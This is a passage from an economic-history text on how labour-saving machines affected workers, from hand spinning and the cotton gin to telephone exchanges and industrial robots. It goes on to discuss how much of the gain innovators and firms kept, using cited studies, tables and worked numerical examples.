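The hand spinners' losses took longer to appear. Schneider finds that a survey of 1797, almost three decades after the first spinning mills, recorded only a handful of places where women had little work or only seasonal work. By then, mills had taken over cotton spinning, but wool and flax were harder to mechanise. An observer in 1797 could reasonably have thought the machines harmless, and the spinners' experience probably encouraged Ricardo's early optimism. The parish replies that recorded widespread lack of work came almost forty years later.

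Many women had spun in the months when farms did not need them. When spinning disappeared they still had the harvest, so they were out of work for part of the year rather than all of it. In the 1830s, 19% of parishes described women's work as seasonal. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helped to create the family with a single male breadwinner. Women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

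Parishes reported that there was no work to be had. This doesn't fit well with some scholars' argument that women left paid work by choice because they preferred housework or leisure, though that may be true of some women. Historians gave the spinners little attention for a long time. Humphries and Schneider, in the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*, explain this partly by the fact that spinners were nearly all women and children who worked at home with simple equipment.

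Mills sold yarn at prices that hand spinners could not match, and buyers chose the cheaper yarn. No lord or slaveholder forced the spinners out, so theirs is the clearest case here of market incentives alone causing harm.

### The Luddites

Crowds destroyed spinning machines in the 1770s, but the best-known campaign against machinery began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Its members signed their letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Most were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-worked frame that was then about two hundred years old. They wanted employers to stop cutting piece rates, hiring untrained workers and making shoddy stockings from pieces of wide cloth. Few objected to the frame itself. They broke the frames of employers who refused their demands and often spared other employers' frames. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of protest "collective bargaining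 by riot".

The Yorkshire Luddites did want to stop a machine. They were croppers, well-paid craftsmen who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, and mill owners were installing frames that did the job and took much less skill to operate. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked Rawfolds Mill and failed to break in. Later that month Luddites shot and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms that spring.

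The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Some Nottinghamshire employers had raised pay for a time, but the machines stayed, and the movement had died out by about 1817.

Weavers gained little more by lawful means. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808, and trade unions were illegal until 1824. Weavers increasingly demanded the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force, an event that became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

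The state protected the mill owners' property and stopped workers from bargaining together. Unions might have slowed the fall in weavers' pay, but it would have been hard to organise 240,000 people who worked at home in a trade anyone could enter, even if the law had allowed it.

### The cotton gin

Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million a year in the early 1830s, and enslaved people in the American South grew much of it. The cotton that grows well across most of that region has seeds that cling to the fibre, and one person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 used wire teeth to pull the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. One person could clean about fifty pounds a day with it.

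The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton and so raised the demand for labour to grow and pick it. Suppose that growing and picking enough cotton for a hundred pounds of clean fibre takes fifty days of work, and that cleaning it takes another hundred days by hand or two days with a gin. The gin then cuts the total from 150 days to 52 and makes cotton much cheaper to produce. The American crop grew 91-fold between 1791 and 1821. On these assumptions, total work would have risen more than thirtyfold, even though each pound took about a third as much work as before. Nearly all of that work would have been in the fields.

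| Cotton crop | Pounds of cotton | Enslaved people, nearest US census |
|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 2 million | 0.7 million (1790) |
| 1821 | 182 million | 1.5 million (1820) |
| About 1860 | about 2 billion | 4.0 million (1860) |

The census figures alone do not show that the gin caused the growth of slavery. Enslaved people also grew tobacco, rice and sugar, and most of the increase came from births, since Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. Prices and forced migration are better evidence of cotton's effect. The price of a young field worker more than tripled between 1800 and 1860, and slaveholders and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, often separating families. The gin's effect also depended on Lancashire's spinning machines, without which there would have been far fewer buyers for the cotton.

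A rise like this in the value of field labour would normally have raised free workers' pay, because they could have left for a planter who offered more. Enslaved workers could not leave, and a planter who wanted more labour had to pay the slaveholder, so competition raised the price of enslaved people instead of their wages. Acemoglu and Johnson point to models in which higher productivity can lower what workers receive, because it gives employers who can use force more to gain from using it. Enslaved people picked roughly four times as much cotton a day by 1860 as in 1800. Historians dispute how much of this increase came from better varieties of cotton and how much from violence.

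Coercion determined who received the gain, but market incentives contributed greatly to the scale of the harm. Planters bought land and enslaved people in response to the price of cotton, and English mills bought the cotton in response to the price of cloth.

### Does coercion let markets off?

A review of *Power and Progress* in City Journal, the magazine of a think tank that favours free markets, argues that Acemoglu and Johnson play down government's part in their own examples. The king's courts tied peasants to their lords and upheld the monasteries' control of mills, and the reviewer considers government's part in cotton slavery too obvious to need explaining. On this view, such cases of coercion are evidence against giving some people legal power over others, and do not show what happens when everyone is free to refuse a bad bargain.

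CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, responds in its discussion of the book that a market economy has no preset rules and that people make them up as they go along. Every market depends on the law to settle what people may own and sell. The Southern cotton trade was highly competitive, and it operated under laws that allowed its participants to own people.

The objection is right that the mill and the gin do not show that free labour markets fail. Abbot Samson's complaint supports it, since he wanted Herbert's mill gone because he knew that free customers would use it. But the objection also implies that market incentives do not spread gains by themselves, because it makes the result depend on legal rights, which people won through politics and, in the American case, a civil war.

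It also leaves out the spinners and weavers. City Journal answers that cheap cloth must have created work for merchants, machine-builders, sailors and dockers. No doubt it did, but many of those jobs were far from the hand spinners' villages. British workers were not entirely free either. Until the 1870s a worker who broke a contract could go to prison, while an employer who did so usually faced only a civil claim. A weaver in 1820 still had a right to leave, which no enslaved person had, but it was worth little to him while there were so few other jobs.

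### How typical these trades were

These histories describe three ways a productive machine can fail to benefit workers: someone may monopolise its use, the workers may be in a crowded trade with few exits, or they may be enslaved. The histories are not evidence of how often this happens, because historians chose these trades for the number of people who suffered in them and have written few books about trades that adjusted quietly. Schneider calls hand spinning atypical both in how many people it employed and in how much machines raised output per worker.

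Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) presents research that uses more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow English bootmaking as it mechanised. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but established bootmakers seldom lost their work. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Handloom weaving, by contrast, took in tens of thousands more people in its worst years, between 1806 and 1820, while its pay fell by more than half.

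## Natural experiments with threshing machines, telephone exchanges and robots

A history of one trade can show what happened to its workers, but seldom what would have happened to them without the machine. Economists try to estimate this with natural experiments, comparing places that a machine reached early, late or not at all for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They have done this for threshing machines on English farms, automatic telephone exchanges in American cities and industrial robots in several countries.

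### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers used to thresh grain by hand through the winter, beating it from the husks with a flail. This earned them up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. It was expensive and unreliable at first, but spread faster after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

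In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot in the name of "Captain Swing", an invented leader like Ned Ludd. The riots spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The unrest also helped bring about voting reform.

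Historians have blamed the machines, a poor harvest, strained poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' role. Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements. Some offered a farm with a threshing machine for sale or lease, and others came from manufacturers who listed their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines mentioned in official farm surveys and matched them all to 9,674 parishes.

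Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6% of those without. Caprettini and Voth also report winter unemployment in 1834 of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. But in their summary of the data, they give average winter unemployment as 12.8% and the average rise from summer to winter as 5.5 percentage points, so the 7.6% and 5.5% figures probably measure the seasonal rise. Summer unemployment was about the same with or without machines, as one would expect if the machines took away winter work.

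### How an instrumental variable works

In a simple comparison that adjusts for population density and a few other differences, parishes had about 0.4 more riots for each recorded machine. This may understate the effect, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, leaving the most restless parishes with the fewest. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using a plough.

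An instrumental variable affects where machines went but has no other effect on the outcome. Caprettini and Voth used heavy clay soil, which no farmer or rioter had chosen, as their instrument. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clays, so parishes on clay had less use for the machines.

The calculation has two parts. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a similar parish with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

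0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots per machine

The instrumental estimate is sixteen times the simple one. Fear of riots may explain some of the difference, but machines missing from the advertisements probably explain more. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the newspapers missed machines at that rate everywhere, many parishes recorded as having no machines did have them, which makes the simple estimate too low. The instrumental estimate would also be too high, because soil's effect on recorded machines would be only about a ninth of its effect on real ones. Correcting the instrumental estimate for this gives roughly 0.7 riots per real machine, much closer to the simple estimate of 0.4.

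The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine also implies too many riots. At that rate, the roughly 600 recorded machines would have caused about 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5 riots per machine. At the low end, the machines would account for roughly two-thirds of the riots, which is possible.

Soil may also have affected riots in other ways. Wheat parishes had more threshing work to lose, but a bad wheat harvest would also have hurt them more. Caprettini and Voth show that parishes with heavy and light soil had similar population density, poor relief and shares of people in farming. Soil did not predict riots before 1830 either, though that test is weak because they found only 679 earlier incidents in about seventy years. They have good evidence that threshing machines made riots more likely, but their estimate of the number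 of riots per machine is very uncertain.

### Labourers who could leave

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing centres, where labourers could more easily leave for another job. It was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which many labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Soil predicts machines too weakly within each half of the data to serve as an instrument, so these are simple comparisons with the same weaknesses as the estimate of 0.4.

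The machines created little new work for the men they displaced, since horses, women and boys could run them. No one knows how long those men were short of money, because the data describe parishes rather than individuals, and riots are a poor measure of lost income.

### Telephone operators who lost their jobs

In 1920 American telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young white women born in the United States, and about 4% of working women in that group did the job. AT&T, the main telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Up to 40% of its operators left each year, so roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 may have been an operator at some point.

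As the network grew, operators had to be able to connect each new subscriber to every existing one, and the number of operators rose quickly. From 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended automatic exchanges, which let callers dial numbers themselves, for large cities. By 1940, 60% of the company's telephones had dials. Switching to dial service took only a few minutes once the equipment was ready, and in smaller cities every subscriber usually switched at once.

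Bigger cities generally switched to automatic exchanges earlier, but managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when, and similar towns could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately and did not recover.

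To learn what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in two censuses ten years apart, which was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees built by users of a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and both groups with neighbours of a similar age and family situation who had other jobs.

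The table gives the effect of the switch on operators by their age in the first census, in percentage points:

| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The effect on whether women in their early twenties worked at all is too small to distinguish from chance. Women over 25, the oldest group, lost the most. For every two whom the switch pushed out of operating, about one was not working at all ten years later. Many young operators would have left anyway, often to marry, so losing the job harmed them less.

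Women who stayed in work were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of comparable operators elsewhere. This figure is based on typical pay in each occupation, because the census did not record wages until 1940, so it leaves out pay cuts within the same occupation.

The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities in the early 1930s. A year after the switch, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had work in other industries, and more than a third had neither. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross also find that older operators were more likely to move away from cities that switched.

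### Women who came later

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Automatic exchanges removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young white American-born women, but the share of the group in work rose by 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, which is just wide enough to include the loss of all those jobs without replacement. But the replacement jobs show up in the census:

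| Occupation | Change per 100 young women in work |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 |

Women in their early twenties often found secretarial work, which paid about as well as telephone operating. Teenagers more often became waitresses. The typical pay of the occupations women worked in fell by 1.9% for those aged 16 to 20 and hardly changed for those aged 21 to 25.

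These jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch, and dialling saved businesses less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. In the task model, a machine that displaces many workers but raises productivity so little should lower wages, unless employers find new tasks for people.

Feigenbaum and Gross think they did. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. For instance, a doctor might hire a medical stenographer, a job title that appeared in this period, to take notes on patients. Employers who had struggled to hire such women while the telephone company was hiring so many now had more to choose from.

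This evidence covers only secretarial work, which replaced about a third of the lost operator jobs. Restaurant work shows no similar spread into new industries. The wage evidence is also limited, because Feigenbaum and Gross could compare wages only in 1940. They found no clear change but could not rule out a rise or fall of 10%. If wages did fall by that much, the young women kept their employment partly by accepting lower pay.

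The recovery also depended on other employers wanting to hire. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, seem to have created fewer replacement jobs for women.

### Robots in American labour markets

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studies the effects in 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

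Because no survey had counted robots by commuting zone, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries before robots spread. If car factories adopt many robots and furniture factories few, Detroit has high exposure and a furniture town has low exposure. American firms might also buy robots because of some other local problem, such as bad labour relations. To keep such causes out of the estimate, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe as an instrument, since it is more likely to reflect improvements in the robots themselves.

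In an area that gained one robot per thousand workers, the employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and the average wage by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. That amounts to about six fewer people in work for each robot. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income.

Welders, assemblers, machinists and other manual workers lost the most jobs, and men lost more than women. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the pay scale, but among people without a college degree the declines reached much higher up the scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear local gains for any education group, including people with master's degrees or doctorates.

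The losses lasted, at least in wages. When the period studied is extended from 1990–2007 to 1990–2014, the estimated effect of each additional robot per thousand workers shrinks to a loss of 0.25 percentage points for employment but grows to a loss of 1.13% for wages. The comparison is a rough guide to how people adjusted, because the added years include the financial crisis.

European adoption is a less convincing instrument than soil, because a common shock, such as Chinese competition, could hit the same industry on both continents. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese imports, other investment and the decline of routine jobs, and the estimates stay negative. The most exposed areas also had no unusual trends in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. An unknown shock remains possible, but it would have had to affect the same industries at the same time.

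### National gains that local comparisons miss

When robots make cars cheaper, people benefit in every town that buys cars. A comparison between towns cancels out this shared benefit. Suppose there are two towns of equal size, and real wages in both start at 100. Robots arrive in only one and cut its wages by 3. Cheaper cars then raise real wages in both towns, by either 1 or 2:

| | Price gain of 1 | Price gain of 2 |
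|---|---|---|
| Town with robots | 98 | 99 |
| Town without robots | 101 | 102 |
| Difference between towns | −3 | −3 |
| Average of both towns | 99.5 | 100.5 |

The two towns differ by 3 in each column, although robots made the country poorer in one case and richer in the other. Comparing towns can also miss profits, since the owners of a Detroit factory may live and spend their money in Florida.

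Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model of trade between areas to add these shared gains back. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 workers per robot, and wages by 0.42%. These losses are about half as large as the local ones, but they depend on the model's assumptions about prices, trade and who receives the profits.

Local comparisons can also miss losses that both places share. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises research showing that firms in France and Spain that adopted robots expanded at the expense of their competitors. If a competitor is in a town without robots, its workers lose too, so comparing the two towns understates the harm.

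Cheaper threshing could have lowered the price of bread in every parish, and a comparison of parishes would not detect that gain. A comparison of cities probably missed much less in the case of telephones, because callers usually paid more after the switch.

### German workers who kept their jobs

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. German firms used far more robots, and the predicted increase in the average district was 4.6 per thousand workers. But more exposed districts did not lose jobs overall. One more robot per thousand workers changed total employment over the twenty years by an estimated 0.07%, with a margin of error of about 0.35%.

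Robots still displaced workers from manufacturing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, puts the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot. Service firms, especially those that sell to other businesses, created enough jobs to offset the loss.

Workers already in German factories were more likely to stay with their employer when robots arrived. Many moved to different tasks in the same plant, often in occupations with higher pay. Young people bore most of the adjustment, because factories hired fewer of them and they started their careers in services instead. More of them went to university rather than into vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run.

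Average earnings hardly changed, but the effects differed widely between workers. Those who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to leave usually took a pay cut from which they did not easily recover. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the research, concluded that workers who kept their jobs accepted lower wages in return for that security. It also found that robots raised productivity but not wages, and so lowered labour's share of income. Both versions found that incumbent workers mostly kept their jobs, but the evidence on their pay is weaker because the two versions reached different conclusions about it.

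Stronger unions may help explain why Germany differed. Dauth and colleagues find that displacement was concentrated in districts where unions were weak. That is consistent with unions pressing employers to move people to new tasks rather than dismiss them, though districts with strong unions may also differ in other ways.

### What the newest studies add

Firms worldwide were using 4.66 million industrial robots in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to industry figures in the 2026 review. The review also describes work by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who studied changes in robot prices in Japan. They found that cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries became more productive and expanded their output. American cotton mills had gained jobs in the same way while demand for cloth was still growing quickly.

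As of 2026, there is therefore evidence of falling employment in the United States, no overall change in Germany and growth in Japan. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method, since the Japanese study starts from robot prices and the other two from each area's mix of industries. But the German study copied the American design and still got a different result, which suggests that the effect of the same kind of machine depends on the economy that adopts it.

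The next robots may affect different jobs. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores American occupations by how far robotics overlaps with the work. Exposure is highest in jobs with low pay and little required education. Occupations that require the least education score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and those that require the most score 1.22 below it. The scores do not measure job losses, and the German factories show that people in highly exposed industries can keep their jobs. But the scores suggest that any losses would fall mainly on people with few savings to live on while they look for other work.

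### Incumbents, entrants and what cushioned them

| | Who lost most | How long the evidence runs | What cushioned the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Farm labourers who depended on winter work | Up to 1834, for parishes only | Nearby industrial towns; access to common land |
| Telephone exchanges | Operators over 25 | Ten years, for individual women | New office and restaurant jobs, mostly for later entrants |
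| Robots in the United States | Manual factory workers | Up to 2014, for local areas | Lower prices and shared profits, nationwide |
| Robots in Germany | Young entrants; workers who had to leave their plant | Twenty years | New tasks in the same plant; service jobs |

Existing workers fared worse than later entrants when telephone exchanges became automatic, but generally fared better than later entrants when German factories adopted robots. This is probably largely because the factories had more need of their existing workers. A car plant with new robots still had other work for people who knew the plant, while an automatic exchange needed few operators. The switch to automatic exchanges raised an operator's chance of having another job in the telephone industry ten years later by only one percentage point.

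Later entrants had an advantage because they could choose a trade after the machine had arrived. A sixteen-year-old in a city that had switched to dial telephones could learn to type, and a young German could go to university, instead of spending years on a skill that a machine was about to replace. This helps only if other trades are hiring. Rural labourers far from a factory town and young women in the cities that the Depression hit hardest had few alternatives.

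Market incentives did much to offset the loss of work. American offices hired typists and mill towns took in farm labourers because employers wanted workers. But most of the jobs went to people who were young or able to move. Older workers already in the affected jobs depended more on their employer or the state. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* reports Di Giacomo and Lerch's 2026 finding that some of the workers who left employment after robots arrived went on to receive disability benefits. In those cases the firm kept its saving on wages, and public insurance paid part of the cost.

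## How much of the gain innovators kept and how much reached buyers

How long a firm keeps what it saves on wages depends largely on how soon rivals can copy its technology. Suppose shirts sell at their cost of 100 pence, which includes a normal return on capital, and a new machine cuts that cost to 80 pence. If anyone may copy the machine, rivals install it and undercut each other until shirts sell for 80 pence, so buyers get the whole saving. If the inventor has a patent, he can charge 99 pence, take customers from everyone still using the old method, and keep 19 pence a shirt until the patent expires. If no rival can ever challenge him, he can keep charging 99 pence indefinitely.

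| | Price for the first 14 years | Price afterwards | Innovator's share of the total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free imitation | 80 | 80 | None |
| A 14-year patent | 99 | 80 | Nearly 60% |
| Lasting market power | 99 | 99 | 95% |

The last column shows the total savings over all future years, discounted at 10% a year and assuming that sales grow by 3% a year. Few patents work this well, because rivals find ways around them.

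### Nordhaus's estimate for American business

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the gain innovators kept in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return to investment and risk, which economists call Schumpeterian profits. Nobody records the saving from each invention, so Nordhaus inferred the innovators' share from how profit margins moved with productivity. Margins should be wider when productivity grows fast if innovators keep most of each saving, but unchanged if rivals copy everything at once.

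His model has two main unknowns: the share of a saving that the innovator keeps in the first year (α), and the rate at which that share erodes as patents expire and rivals catch up (λ). When productivity grows at a steady rate h, the extra profit settles at a fixed percentage of costs:

extra profit margin = α × h ÷ (λ − h)

With α at 7% and λ at 20% a year, productivity growth of 1% a year gives an extra margin of 0.37%, and growth of 2% gives 0.78%.

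Nordhaus measured productivity as output relative to labour and capital combined. In the simplest versions of his calculation, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.4 to 0.5 points on the profit margin. The increase would have been about five points if innovators had kept the whole saving in the first year. Across eight versions of the calculation, his estimates of the share they kept that year ranged from about 6% to 10%, and he settled on 7%.

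His attempts to estimate the erosion rate from the same data gave impossible results, such as negative rates, so he assumed 20% a year, which fits the evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents. On these figures, the shirt would sell for 81.4 pence in the machine's first year and about 80.5 pence five years later.

Using the same growth and discount rates as in the table above, Nordhaus concluded that innovators captured 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations over all future years. Across all versions of his calculation, the figure ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. A first-year share of 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates, gives about 2.2%, while a share of exactly 7% gives about 1.8%, which hardly changes the conclusion. Innovators' extra profits were 0.19% a year of the value of the capital stock, when American non-financial companies were earning about 5.9% after tax.

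The assumed erosion rate matters less than one might expect. If the share erodes by 40% a year instead of 20%, the estimated first-year share roughly doubles but disappears faster. A more serious weakness is that the method counts profits as gains from innovation only if they rise and fall with productivity growth. A company that earned the same high margin every decade from an old invention that nobody could challenge would add nothing to the estimate. The 2.2% is therefore good evidence that most new savings soon reached other people, but only weak evidence about lasting monopolies.

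The average also covers industries where innovators kept very different shares of the gain. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) contrasts weather forecasting, where anyone can use new knowledge, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of the benefit. Productivity grew very fast in farming, but neither farmers nor the makers of farm equipment earned correspondingly high profits.

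### Buyers, owners and displaced workers

Innovators can keep almost nothing while owners of capital in general receive a growing share of income, so the other 97.8% did not necessarily all go to workers. In the yarn workshop imagined earlier, competition left the owner with no extra profit, yet the labour share fell because he had twice as much capital earning the normal rate.

Rich households gain more money from lower prices because they buy more. If all prices fall by 1%, a household that spends £100,000 a year gains £1,000 and one that spends £10,000 gains £100. How much a particular invention helps the poor depends on whether it lowers the price of things they buy, such as bread and shirts, or of luxuries such as yachts.

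Nordhaus also did not subtract the losses of displaced workers. His total therefore overstates the benefit to society when those workers, like many hand spinners, do not soon find other work at similar pay.

### Cotton prices and cotton profits

British cotton is the best-documented early case of savings passing to buyers. Harley traced the price of a standard 29-yard piece of cloth for printing and split it into the raw cotton, the spinning and the weaving. The figures are in shillings, adjusted for the cost of living:

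| | 1782–85 | 1796–1800 | 1811–15 | 1826–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Spinning | 31.5 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Price of the cloth | 49.0 | 30.9 | 19.5 | 9.8 |

The spinning row covers the spinners' wages, the machines and the mill owner's profit, and it shrank by 92%. If mill owners had kept most of the saving, that row would have stayed large. By the late 1790s spinning cost 23.3 shillings less per piece than in the early 1780s. Buyers of cloth received 18.1 shillings of this, over three-quarters. Most of the rest went to handloom weavers and their employers during their short boom.

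According to Clark (2004), in *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860*, turning cotton into a pound of yarn cost a week of an unskilled labourer's wages in 1784 and less than three hours' wages in 1832. Many of the buyers who benefited were foreigners, since Britain exported 65% of its cotton goods by 1860.

Profits were ordinary for much of this time. Harley finds that the weaving firm of Cardwell and Birley earned an average of 11.4% a year on its capital between 1777 and 1809, after an allowance for the partners' work as managers. Samuel Greg's spinning mill at Quarry Bank earned 9.9% or 12.9% between 1797 and 1815, depending on how fast its machinery wore out. A third firm, William Gray and Sons, lost an average of £261 a year between 1801 and 1810, probably after paying some interest to the family. Lenders to such firms typically received 5%, so the two profitable firms earned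 a premium of five to eight percentage points for a risky business. Cardwell and Birley's return, before the managers' allowance, went from a loss of 10% in 1793 to a gain of 45% in 1795.

Three firms are a small sample, and all three survived while many others failed, so the industry's average was probably lower. The records also end before the years when, on Allen's estimates, scarce capital pushed the national profit rate above 20%.

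Toms (2021) finds in *Financing Cotton* that the first firms to automate spinning earned higher returns for only a few years before new producers arrived, and that power weaving brought no similar rise in profits. Joel Mokyr has argued, by contrast, that innovating firms kept unusually high profits for decades because outsiders could not raise the money to compete with them. Quarry Bank's accounts are hard to reconcile with a shortage of money, since the mill had £69,047 in the bank in September 1810, about two-thirds of its total assets.

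But ordinary profits in the mills do not prove that buyers got the rest of the gain. In an earlier paper, *Capital market efficiency in the British industrial revolution* (2013), Toms argues that cotton firms could have earned very high profits but lost them to expensive credit, suppliers with monopolies, and fraud. If so, some of the gain would have gone to financiers and suppliers. Whatever they took from spinning, though, had to come out of a sum that had fallen to 2.5 shillings a piece. The fall in prices is much better documented than anyone's profits, and it leaves little room for anyone to have kept a large hidden gain from spinning.

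### What inventors earned

Richard Arkwright and his partner Jedediah Strutt became very rich from Arkwright's spinning frame. Samuel Crompton never made a fortune from his spinning mule, although it became one of the most important machines of the age. John Kay, who invented a device that sped up hand weaving, failed to defend his patent in court and left for France in 1753. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016), Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on the power loom without producing a profitable one. Parliament gave him £10,000 in 1809 after he complained that others had infringed his patents. William Horrocks built the first commercially successful power loom, but it barely covered its costs.

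Stories like these long persuaded historians that inventors seldom made money. *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution* (Bottomley 2019) checked this against the estates of 422 inventors who died between 1800 and 1870. One in seven left more than £50,000, compared with about one in 650 of all men who died in 1858. To separate the rewards of invention from those of a good family, the paper also compared inventors with their brothers. Of the 143 inventors with a traceable brother, 28 (20%) left more than £50,000, as did 11 of their 253 brothers (4%).

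Bottomley concludes that inventing was profitable. There is strong evidence that inventors were rich, but the evidence that inventing made them rich is a little weaker, because a man with the drive to perfect a machine might have outearned his brothers in any trade. Historians are also more likely to know the names of inventors whose machines succeeded.

Inventors can become rich while keeping only the small percentage Nordhaus estimated, because the total benefit can be very large and the owners few. Suppose an invention is worth £1 billion to society and its ten owners keep 2.2%. Each owner receives £2.2 million. If ten million buyers share the rest equally, each gains about £98.

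Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, finds that cotton spinning gained more from the later period of small improvements, when machines became larger and faster and needed fewer workers, than from the famous machines that came before. One person cannot easily own a long series of small improvements made in many different mills. *Industry Growth not Necessarily Industry Profits* (2009) quotes a passage by Clark saying that firms also learned from their competitors by hiring away skilled workers. By 1900 Britain had about two thousand cotton firms.

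### Has market power grown since 1980?

Industries with only a few large sellers may pass on much less of a saving. Economists measure a firm's power over prices by its markup, the percentage by which its price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) found that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while average profits rose from 1% to 8% of sales. The median markup did not change, so the increase came from high-markup firms raising their markups further and from customers moving to those firms.

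A rise that large could wipe out the benefit to buyers of cheaper production. If the marginal cost of a product fell from 100 to 80 while its markup rose from 21% to 61%, its price would rise from 121 to about 129. Not all of the higher markup would be profit, because it also has to pay for research, software and head offices.

The size of the rise is now in serious doubt. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the original article, found that its code had dropped 27% of the observations for reasons the article never mentioned. When they put the missing firms back, nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance. Markups for that sector are unreliable because the database counts the interest firms receive as sales but usually leaves out the interest they pay. Calculated this way, the mortgage company Fannie Mae's markup was 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance,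 the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35%. At those markups, the price of the product in the example would fall from 130 to 108, and buyers would receive most of the benefit.

De Loecker and his co-authors replied that outliers among drug companies explained the new result. Benkard and colleagues then excluded the whole drug industry, and the result hardly changed. They found that markups within existing firms had fallen on average. But they confirmed that sales had shifted towards firms with high markups, and that the highest markups had risen, though by about half as much as in the original article.

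There is a further difficulty, which bears directly on labour-saving technology. Nobody can observe marginal cost, so these studies calculate the markup from company accounts:

markup ratio = (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs) × responsiveness of output to those inputs

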